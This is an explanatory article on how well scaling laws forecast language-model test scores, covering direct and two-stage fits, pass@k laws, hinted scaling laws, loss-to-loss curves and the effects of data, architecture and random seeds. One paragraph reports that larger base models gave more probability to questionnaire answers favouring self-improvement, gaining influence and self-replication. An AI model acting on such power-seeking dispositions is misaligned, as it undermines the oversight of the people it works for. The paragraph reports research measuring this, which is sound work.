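Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the closest rival 1%, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. A larger model is better at identifying the kind of answer the question calls for, and gives the two options 4% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved from 3.9 to 3.2, but it now gets the question wrong. A forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible.

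They also found a limit to the 2023 argument about metrics. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous metric that measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, did not restore the lost predictability, because this score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Still, correlations for single questions exaggerate the difficulty of forecasting a whole test. Averaging the questions partly cancels their separate ups and downs, except where a change in the model affects many questions in the same way.

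### Going through the loss, or straight from compute

Forecasters have tried several ways round these problems.

| Method | What the forecaster fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage fit | Compute to loss, then loss to score | Some models that already score above chance |
| Direct fit | Compute to score | Ladder models that already score above chance |
| Pass-rate law | Compute to the chance of success within k attempts | Many attempts at every problem |
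| Learned predictor | A neural network trained on records of past runs | The early part of the run in question |
| Proxy metric | Agreement with an expert's solution, then score | Expert solutions and the early part of the run |
| Hinted scaling law | Compute and amount of help to score | Reference solutions or a stronger model |

In a two-stage fit, the forecaster first relates compute to a loss, often the model's error on the test's correct answers, and then relates that loss to the score, usually with an S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta used this approach for Llama 3.

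The first stage can use runs of every size, but the second needs models whose scores have begun to rise. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both stages to the smaller Delphi models alone, they got practically a flat line at zero, which missed the largest model's GSM8K score by 16 to 24 points. The Delphi project's own forecast avoided this by fitting the second curve to eleven stronger models from outside the ladder. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger models to use. Using outside models also helps only if different training recipes share one curve from loss to score.

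Even with a good second curve, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose the score rises from 12% to 88% while the loss falls by 0.2. Halfway up, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 10 points, although 0.02 is only 1% of a loss of 2. The largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of its curve, and van Adrichem and colleagues found its predicted score very sensitive to small errors in the first stage.

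Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, leave out the loss altogether. They first rescale each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

On a test with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. They then fit the rescaled score, here written simply as Q, to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

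A and α differ from test to test. With α = 0.2, a model that scores 20% would score 36% with ten times the compute, 53% with a hundred times and 67% with a thousand times. With a tenth of the compute it would score 8%, and with a hundredth 2%. The formula therefore needs only two constants to produce an S-shaped curve. A chain of steps with steadily falling errors would produce the same formula, but the Apple team does not explain why real tests should follow it. The formula also assumes that enough compute leads to a perfect score, which is impossible on a test with mislabelled questions. For those tests, the team gives a variant with a lower ceiling.

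The team trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and scored them on twelve popular tests. It used runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

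Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound from one stage to the next. But their two-stage curves also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average, so some of the difference may come from the particular curves they used. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, isolated the second stage by using each run's true later loss as the input to S-shaped curves. The average error on 66 tasks was still 3.56 points, over runs that included unfamiliar model families, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave much of the problem unsolved.

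### The 39% result

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. The rest included tasks on which performance jumped, fluctuated or got worse with scale. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter how performance on a task scaled.

The Apple team's direct fits are compatible with this view, although the team presents them as a challenge to it. The team used a single modern recipe, trained at dozens of budgets, chose well-established tests, and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. It also excluded from each fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The team says extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. When it trained a second ladder of models on a different body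 of web text, scores rose more than ten points above chance on only eight of the twelve tests.

So the 39% is closer to what a forecaster should expect for a task picked from a list, while the two-point error is closer to what is possible once a ladder is dense and its scores have already started to climb. Nobody knows a task's threshold until some model has crossed it. Existing models may all be below the threshold for the milestones people most want to forecast, which would leave no usable data for a direct fit.

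### Allowing many attempts

Allowing more attempts brings the threshold down. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a researcher samples n attempts at a problem and s of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Five successes in 1,000 attempts give a pass@1 of 0.5% but a pass@100 of 41%. A model that looks hopeless on one attempt can therefore have a measurable score on a hundred.

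Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a law of this form for each value of k:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with many saved checkpoints, and tested it on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder set of competition problems. In a backtest on GSM8K, they removed Pythia-12B, the model that took the most compute to train, and predicted its results from the other models. The forecasts were useful only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half for forecasts of 10,000 attempts. When the fit used only models below that range, both the predictions and the fitted constants became unreliable.

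The fitted law also changes with the number of attempts, k. As k rises, the floor E₀ falls, reaching zero by about a hundred attempts, and the exponent α increases from 0.12 to 0.38 across the tested range. For a single attempt, the fitted floor on GSM8K was about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise these models' pass rate above e⁻², or 14%. The largest Delphi model, built with a different recipe, scored 25.9%, so a fitted limit like this describes at most one model family's curve.

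The same study also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, a worked answer known to be correct. The constants of this law were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use it for a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that the model will assign to the reference solutions, so the forecast would again require two stages.

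### Watching a run from its early stages

Some methods use the early part of a training run to forecast the rest. Hu and colleagues, including all three researchers who reported the 39% result, suspected that no simple formula could cover tasks on which performance may improve, stall or get worse. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 open training runs. It uses a run's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of text to predict later accuracies, with a range of uncertainty.

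Given the first 20% of each new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true loss. It also did well on a model with a partly different architecture and on tasks absent from its training data. Its 80% prediction ranges contained about 78% of the results. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from the accuracy record and the more flexible predictor, and the rest came from the detailed probabilities.

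These errors come from a different kind of forecast, made after a run has started. NeuNeu can help a developer decide whether to stop a run, and it ranked the final results of competing runs correctly 77% of the time. It cannot predict what a run will achieve before the run begins. It also covers only classification tasks, on which accuracy starts to improve much earlier than it does in open-ended work.

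*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts an expert's solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to each of the expert's steps, given the previous ones. The team built 80 measures of this agreement, which give different tokens different weights. One example is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens.

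They then followed the pretraining of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, up to step 80,000 and predicted its scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Forecasts from the proxy were typically off by 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the proxy did best on only five of the ten tests, and on one test it missed by 7 points while the compute forecast was nearly perfect. A forecaster therefore also has to choose which measure to use, and nobody has shown that curves fitted to one model size also fit another.

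### Hinted scaling laws

The Stanford team found a way to extract information from models that score close to zero before the large run begins. They give each model an adjustable amount of help. The hint level H sets the amount, and H = 0 is the original test. The team tried three kinds of hint:

- In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution and has to continue from there. H is the fraction it sees.
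- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. H is the share left visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose every token. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

For the first two kinds, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model could not copy it. For logit mixing on Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Its prompt included the full solution and a request to solve the problem another way.

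Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help for every model, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas without hints the ladder stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP. More help had much the same effect as more scale. The team could therefore describe both with one law, written here with relabelled constants:

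$$Q(c, H) = \max\bigl(F,\; q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Q is accuracy and c is the base-10 logarithm of compute. F is the floor accuracy of weak models, and q₀ and q₁ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ is the increase in the hint level H that has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 6, that increase would be 0.25. To make a forecast, the researcher fits the law to the small models at every hint level, then sets H to zero and c to the logarithm of the planned compute.

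Using logit mixing and only models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the team forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. The standard law, an S-shaped curve fitted to the unhinted scores, was 13 points too low on the same models and still 12 points too low with models up to 10²² FLOP. It predicted too high a score when the team fitted it to just the three smallest models, which had at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The error can have either sign because scores near zero hardly constrain the steepness of the curve. The worst case came from Qwen2.5, a family of released models, on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition. From the two smallest models, the standard law predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast from hints missed by 3 points.

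Across Delphi on GSM8K and four families of released models on harder tests, hints cut the median error from the standard law's 21 points to 4.3. For the released families, the team averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. The standard law is a weak baseline here, since few forecasters would publish a prediction of 100% from two scores near zero, and the Apple team's procedure would discard such scores and give no forecast. But hints also beat the two-stage method on Delphi, as well as a version that used repeated attempts instead of hints. An error of 4.3 points is still not small when the true score is 12%.

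The kind of help matters. Suppose the evaluator simply hands the model the correct answer with probability H. The hinted score is then

$$Q(H) = H + (1-H)\,Q(0)$$

which depends on nothing except the unhinted score. Two models that both score zero without help would have identical hinted scores, however much closer one of them was to solving the problems. The Stanford team proves the general point: if the hinted score is a fixed function of the unhinted one, no forecaster can do better with the hints than without them. A useful hint has to let a model's partial understanding affect the result.

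That requirement explains some of the method's weaknesses. A very weak model can make little use of a partial solution. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when shown the entire solution except the answer. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation on Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave ones that were much too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. Logit mixing can help even a very weak model, but it requires a good teacher that uses the same tokenization as the model being tested. Most of the released families had no such teacher. When the team used a large model from the same family instead, the solutions were often unnatural and the forecasts poor.

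Random variation between training runs also affects accuracy. The accurate Delphi forecasts averaged three training runs with different random seeds at each budget below the largest. When most budgets had only the original single run, the average error across the different fits rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was also the only true ladder in the study. The developers of the other families may have changed more than size between one model and the next, so it is unclear how much of the error on those families comes from the method. All of these forecasts were backtests. The team knew the largest models' scores, or could measure them, while it was developing the method, whereas Marin had registered its loss forecast before the run.

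Hints can also help compare weak models. For seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without hints. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions, the ranking of seven weak models by single attempts had almost nothing in common with their ranking by the best of 50 attempts. At such low scores, which model is more capable depends on the number of attempts, so any method of comparing them has to specify that number.

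### Whether loss laws say anything about abilities

In 2024, before most of this work, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Scaling Myths* that people read far too much into scaling laws. Like Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, they objected that people don't care about the loss these laws predict. Users want new abilities, and no comparable law predicts when those will appear. Past increases in scale brought new abilities, but in their view no known regularity justified confidence that this would continue indefinitely.

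Later evidence mostly supports them on the loss itself. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from six families and found that their loss on web text poorly predicted their ranking on hard reasoning tests, with an average correlation of 0.36. A combination of the team's proxy measures reached 0.81. Hu and colleagues' predictions still had some error when they supplied the true loss, which also suggests that loss alone is not enough to predict which problems a model will solve.

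The claim that abilities follow no regular course looks too strong. OpenAI's coding forecast was a partial exception in 2023. The direct fits and hinted laws describe abilities themselves, with errors of a few points. For Delphi, the hinted law did so across a thousandfold increase in compute, starting from models that could barely solve a problem. But these regularities hold for specific tests and mostly for a single recipe, and none has been checked over a wide enough range to justify the word "indefinitely".

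The objection still mostly holds for abilities that no system has yet shown. Hinted laws require a correct solution to every problem, and for the harder tests the Stanford team got its solutions from the strongest models available. It kept an HLE question only if it could generate a correct solution with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After this and other filters, 176 of the 2,500 questions remained, all of which an existing system could already solve. A human expert would have to write the solution to a problem that no system can solve, and nobody could write one for an open research problem.

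## Whether data, architecture and chance matter at equal loss

Loss on web text poorly predicted how Patel and colleagues' reasoning models ranked on hard tests, but those models differed in almost every way, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. A better way to test whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities is to train many models, changing one thing at a time, and check whether models with the same loss still perform equally well.

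### How one loss relates to another

A model has as many losses as there are texts to test it on. A loss-to-loss law relates two of them, usually the loss on general text, L_x, and the loss on the correct answers to a task, L_y:

$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Both losses are measured on the same model. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses on x and y for models trained on a particular body of text, so L_x − E_x is the reducible loss on general text. The exponent κ determines how strongly progress on general text carries over to the task, and K sets the scale. Researchers call this relationship a shifted power law because it is a power law once the irreducible losses are subtracted.

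The formula follows from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose each loss falls towards its own floor as a power of compute:

$$L_x - E_x = A_x C^{-\alpha_x}, \qquad L_y - E_y = A_y C^{-\alpha_y}$$

Solving the first equation for C and substituting the result into the second gives the shifted power law, with κ = α_y/α_x and K = A_y/A_x^κ. If κ is 2, halving the reducible loss on general text quarters the reducible loss on the task.

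The relation between loss and capability leaves out compute, which makes it suitable for testing whether equal loss always means equal capability. A more efficient training recipe lets a developer reach a given loss with less compute, but it doesn't necessarily change the curve. If the claim is true, models from every recipe will lie on one curve. If a recipe has its own curve, its models can have the same loss on general text as another recipe's models and still do better or worse on the task.

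### Changing one factor at a time

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues fitted such curves to more than 6,000 checkpoints in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). For each configuration, they collected 200 to 800 checkpoints from different model sizes, stages of training and random seeds. They estimated the two floors from ordinary scaling laws and then fitted K and κ. To test a factor's effect, they compared models that matched in the other main factors and looked for a shift in the curve.

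| Factor changed | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational content), C4 (cleaned general web text), The Pile (a mixed collection) | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT against Mamba | Limited |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
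| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimisation | Two learning rates, two schedules, two levels of weight decay | Negligible |

Mamba had nearly the same curve as Llama and GPT when trained on the same text, which is surprising because their architectures are very different. Llama and GPT are transformers, which can directly access every earlier token in their context. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text. An earlier experiment had found one curve for more than 30 models, but those models all had the same architecture. Changing the training text moved the curve every time, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly.

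The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. The models that the team trained had at most about 420 million parameters. The team added larger public models but still lacked some combinations of data, tokenizer and architecture. Most runs with Adam, one of the two optimisers tried, failed to converge, and the team excluded them. Some public models also fell noticeably off the expected curve. The team suspects that the cause is weight tying, which uses the same parameters to represent tokens at the input and output, but did not test this. It also cites Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who added layers to a model during training and found a different relation between loss and accuracy. The finding about architecture therefore covers the designs and training methods in common use, and a new one could still have a different curve.

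The measure of performance was also limited, since the tests were mostly short multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science, scored by the loss on the correct answer. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on that test followed the law closely. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so two models on the same loss-to-loss curve can get different scores.

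### What the individual models show

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also publish losses for individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training, which show roughly how large these effects are. The average in the last column includes a fifth test, ARC-Challenge.

| Model and training text | Average loss on five general corpora | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
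| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |

The two Mamba models have almost the same average loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.87. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that equal loss means equal capability whatever the data. The model trained on C4 is slightly ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, but far behind on MMLU's academic questions. MMLU accounts for about two thirds of the difference in average test loss. Some of the MMLU gap may reflect format rather than knowledge, since a model that has seen few multiple-choice questions will give any of the listed answers a low probability.

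The two models' losses are also equal only when averaged over five corpora. The C4 model has a loss of 3.17 on C4 text and 3.31 on FineWeb-Edu text, while the FineWeb-Edu model has 3.66 and 2.90. A forecaster who compared their losses on educational text alone would have correctly expected the FineWeb-Edu model to do better on school science.

The architecture still makes some difference. Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both reach a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but Llama's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 higher, so it gives the tokens of the correct answers roughly two thirds of the probability that Mamba does. A slightly smaller pair of models shows a similar gap. On the other two training sets, the architectures are closer and neither is consistently better. In these comparisons, changing the architecture moves the average test loss by up to about 0.2, while changing the training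 data moves it by up to about 0.9.

### Two data mixes with the same loss

In a hypothetical example of how such a shift could affect a forecast, developer A trains mostly on general web text, while developer B replaces some of that text with mathematics. Both models reach a loss of 2.6 on the same sample of general text, and κ is 1 for both mixes.

| | A: mostly web text | B: more mathematics |
|---|---|---|
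| Floor on general text, E_x | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Floor on the mathematics test, E_y | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| K | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Loss on general text | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Loss on the mathematics test | 1.5 × 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.50 | 1.2 × 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.84 |

The exponential of minus the loss is the typical probability a model assigns to each correct token, which is 8% for A and 16% for B. For a five-token answer, B's model assigns about 27 times as much probability to the full answer as A's does.

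To match B's loss of 1.84 on mathematics, A would have to lower its loss on general text to 2.16, which means cutting its reducible loss from 0.8 to 0.36. With the compute exponent of 0.175 used in the earlier example, that takes nearly a hundred times as much compute. No amount of compute would bring A's loss on the mathematics test below 1.3, whereas B's can fall to 1.0. But B has a higher floor on general text, so it will need more compute than A to reach very low losses there, and a test of everyday knowledge might favour A.

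### What the data determines and what the loss determines

Lourie and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the training data determines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines how far along that curve a model is, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to get there. They call the link between loss and capability at fixed data the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss).

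They checked this on small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, including many with randomly chosen architectures, using six multiple-choice tests. On the tests that such small models can partly solve, pre-norm and post-norm designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. The trend was noisy for some tasks, and accuracy need not rise steadily as loss falls. The correspondence is therefore compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably, because models with the same loss can have similar scores even when the score at a lower loss can't be predicted.

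The correspondence is therefore more useful for choosing an architecture than for forecasting a milestone. An architecture that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability on the curve with less compute, so a researcher can choose it without knowing what those capabilities are. A forecaster needs to know which capabilities correspond to each loss, and has to estimate the curve from models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues state that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so a developer can't choose between two sets of training text by loss alone, and an outsider who doesn't know what a company trained on can't tell which curve applies.

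Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) rely on a broader version of the claim in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They speculate that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, meaning that lower loss never brings lower capability. They conclude that cheaply trained models will approach the best ones, because additional compute reduces the loss by less and less. As evidence, they fit an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores against loss. But they calculated each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens instead of measuring it. Two models of the same size trained on the same amount of text would therefore get the same loss whatever the text was, so the fit can't show whether the choice of data matters. They explicitly assume a fixed distribution of data, and they say they are uncertain whether their argument holds for systems trained by reinforcement learning or on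 synthetic text.

Equal loss is a better guide to equal performance when the loss is measured on the task itself. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted a curve from loss on MMLU answers to MMLU accuracy, using their own models. The curve also predicted the accuracy of models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, which other developers had trained on other data. Scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss when the model just had to choose a letter, but 61% when the evaluators listed the options and computed probabilities over the full text of each answer. The second format barely reduced the best accuracy. So models trained with different recipes may follow the same curve from task loss to score, even though they differ in how general loss relates to task loss. If so, the data matters mainly because it affects how much a given improvement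 on general text lowers the loss on the task.

### Gaps between domains

Even when the data mix stays fixed, a model does not improve at the same rate on everything. Held and colleagues measure the differences with relative scaling laws. If the losses on a baseline domain b and a comparison domain t both fall as powers of compute, their ratio is a power of compute too:

$$G(C) = \frac{L_t(C)}{L_b(C)} = \gamma\, C^{\,\beta_b - \beta_t}$$

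The constant γ reflects the initial disparity between the domains, and β_b and β_t are their rates of improvement. When the comparison domain starts with the higher loss, it catches up if the exponent is negative and falls further behind if it is positive. Ignoring the floors, the exponent equals β_b(1 − κ), so the domain catches up when κ, its loss-to-loss exponent against the baseline, is greater than 1.

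To fit these laws, the team trained 255 models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets. CommonPile contains only openly licensed material, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC adds machine-written rephrasings to web text. On all three, the gaps between academic subjects in MMLU narrowed with scale. With Nemotron-CC, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over this range, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, an exponent of about −0.05, or roughly 11% for every tenfold increase in compute.

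Extending that line through another tenfold increase would give a ratio of about 0.92. The humanities would have overtaken the sciences, and the gap would then widen in the other direction. This is a weakness of the formula, which has no floors and nothing to make the domains settle at parity. It describes the trend within the measured range, and Held and colleagues recommend treating it as an empirical diagnostic.

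The gaps also depended on the training corpus. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the humanities still trailed the sciences by 12% with DCLM Baseline, compared with about 4 or 5% with the other two corpora. A small model's weak subjects are therefore a poor guide to a large model's, but the corpus affects how quickly those weaknesses disappear as compute increases.

The team compared the loss on regional varieties of written English with the loss on American English. For each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English caught up by 0.3 to 0.5%, while Sri Lankan and Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.9%. The gap for Singaporean English stayed roughly constant. Across ten varieties, the rate of catching up correlated strongly, at 0.82 to 0.84, with the estimated number of English speakers online in the country when linguists collected the test texts. In models trained on CommonPile, Singaporean English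 started slightly behind Nigerian English and overtook it at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

These shifts came from model size. When the team enlarged the models and kept the amount of text constant, the gaps changed much as before. When it trained one small model on increasing amounts of text, every variety improved at the same rate and the gaps did not change. If this holds generally, a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for longer could have the same average loss but different gaps between varieties. The differences would be a few percent at most, so they weaken the equal-loss claim only slightly, by limiting it to averages. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could also have missed them, because their finding that size has a negligible effect is based on average losses.

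The team applied the same method to questionnaires that test whether a model agrees with statements describing risky behavior. As compute grew, the models gave more probability to answers favoring self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Answers that expressed scheming or resistance to correction stayed level or became less likely. The split was mild with CommonPile and sharper with the two web-based corpora. These were small models before any post-training, and a probability on a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a system would do. But a forecaster who averaged the questionnaires into one "risk score" would have missed these different trends.

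### Models that predict alike and transfer differently

Experiments on artificial text show that models with equal loss can still differ in how useful they are for new tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated text from known probabilistic rules and from an existing language model with a restricted vocabulary, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in hidden words until their loss was almost at that minimum, and therefore practically the same.

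The team then froze each model and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activations. One task was to identify a grammatical category in the rules that had generated the sentence. A normally trained model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204, and its probe was right 89.9% of the time. A model of the same design, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, had a loss of 3.206, but its probe was right 83.1% of the time. A lookup table of the exact probabilities has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but its probe was right 71.2% of the time.

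Ordinary training choices also affected accuracy independently of loss. Accuracy continued to rise when the team kept training after the loss had stopped falling. At equal loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.

Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss around the final parameters. Many settings of the parameters can give the same minimal loss. Some lie in flat regions, where small changes in the parameters barely raise the loss, and others lie in steep ones. Training uses random samples of text, so the parameters keep moving a little even at the minimum. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, they drift towards flatter regions. It measured steepness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, which was 8.0 for the normal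 model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. Larger models ended up in flatter regions than smaller ones.

How far this counts against the claim depends on how one defines capability. A model at the minimal loss gives the true probability for every hidden word, so any two such models fill in blanks the same way. They differ only once somebody trains something new on top of them. The result therefore limits the equal-loss claim to models before post-training. It also applies to models at the minimal loss, which real language models don't reach, since nobody can compute that loss for real text and approaching it is too expensive. Above the minimal loss, two models can have the same average loss but make different predictions, so they may differ even before further training.

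Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Tay and colleagues that a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. The newer loss-to-loss curves, however, show only a small effect of architecture. Both results can be right if architecture affects how well a model adapts to further training more than it affects what the model can do without that training.

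### When a lower loss gives a worse final model

A model's loss can fall and its scores rise throughout pretraining without the final checkpoint being the best starting point for post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, and chose the best learning rate for each one. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

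Checkpoints from a single run are flawed evidence because the learning rate at the end of pretraining differs from one to the next. The team therefore trained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. As pretraining lengthened, the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning therefore fell and then rose, because the growing sensitivity eventually hurt more than the extra pretraining helped.

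A simple formula, used here only for illustration, reproduces the pattern. Let the base model's loss fall with the number of tokens D as usual, and let the damage from fine-tuning grow as another power of D:

$$L_{\text{after}}(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + s\,D^{c}$$

The constant s is larger when fine-tuning changes the parameters more. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further pretraining begins to hurt:

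$$D^{*} = \left(\frac{b\,B}{c\,s}\right)^{1/(b+c)}$$

When s is larger, pretraining stops helping sooner. If b and c are both 0.35, doubling s reduces the number of tokens at which this happens to 37% of what it was. Springer and colleagues likewise found that it happened earlier with larger learning rates and stronger noise. A developer can delay it by fine-tuning more gently, but the model may then learn less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

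This result goes beyond a difference in capability at equal loss. The model with the lower pretraining loss was worse after post-training, so pretraining losses don't always predict even which of two models will end up better. A forecast from a scaling ladder that records only base-model losses would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

The effect has so far appeared only in small models trained on a great deal of text. OLMo-1B reached its turning point at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, against the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The team did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Nobody has established that the ratio is what matters, but if it is, that model would need about 17 trillion tokens to show the effect. Such ratios are plausible, since Meta trained Llama-3-8B on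 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The damage also varied by task. When the team taught OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the image task kept rising with longer pretraining, while some of its older language abilities got worse. The study did not test reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training.

Longer training led to flatter regions and better transfer in the artificial-language experiments, but to greater sensitivity and worse transfer in OLMo and the small controlled models. This tension is unresolved, though the settings differ in several ways. The artificial-language models were already at the minimal loss, and the team judged them mostly by linear probes, which leave the parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them. A forecaster can't yet say from first principles which effect will be stronger in a new model.

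### What chance decides

Two training runs with the same recipe and scale still differ in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Developers usually train only one model at each scale, so published scaling curves rarely show how much the seed matters. To find out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

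In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, most models either could add the longer numbers or failed almost completely. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those that succeeded, but the most common result jumped from near zero to a high score. Depending on which random seed a researcher used, the scaling curve could look like smooth improvement or an abrupt new ability.

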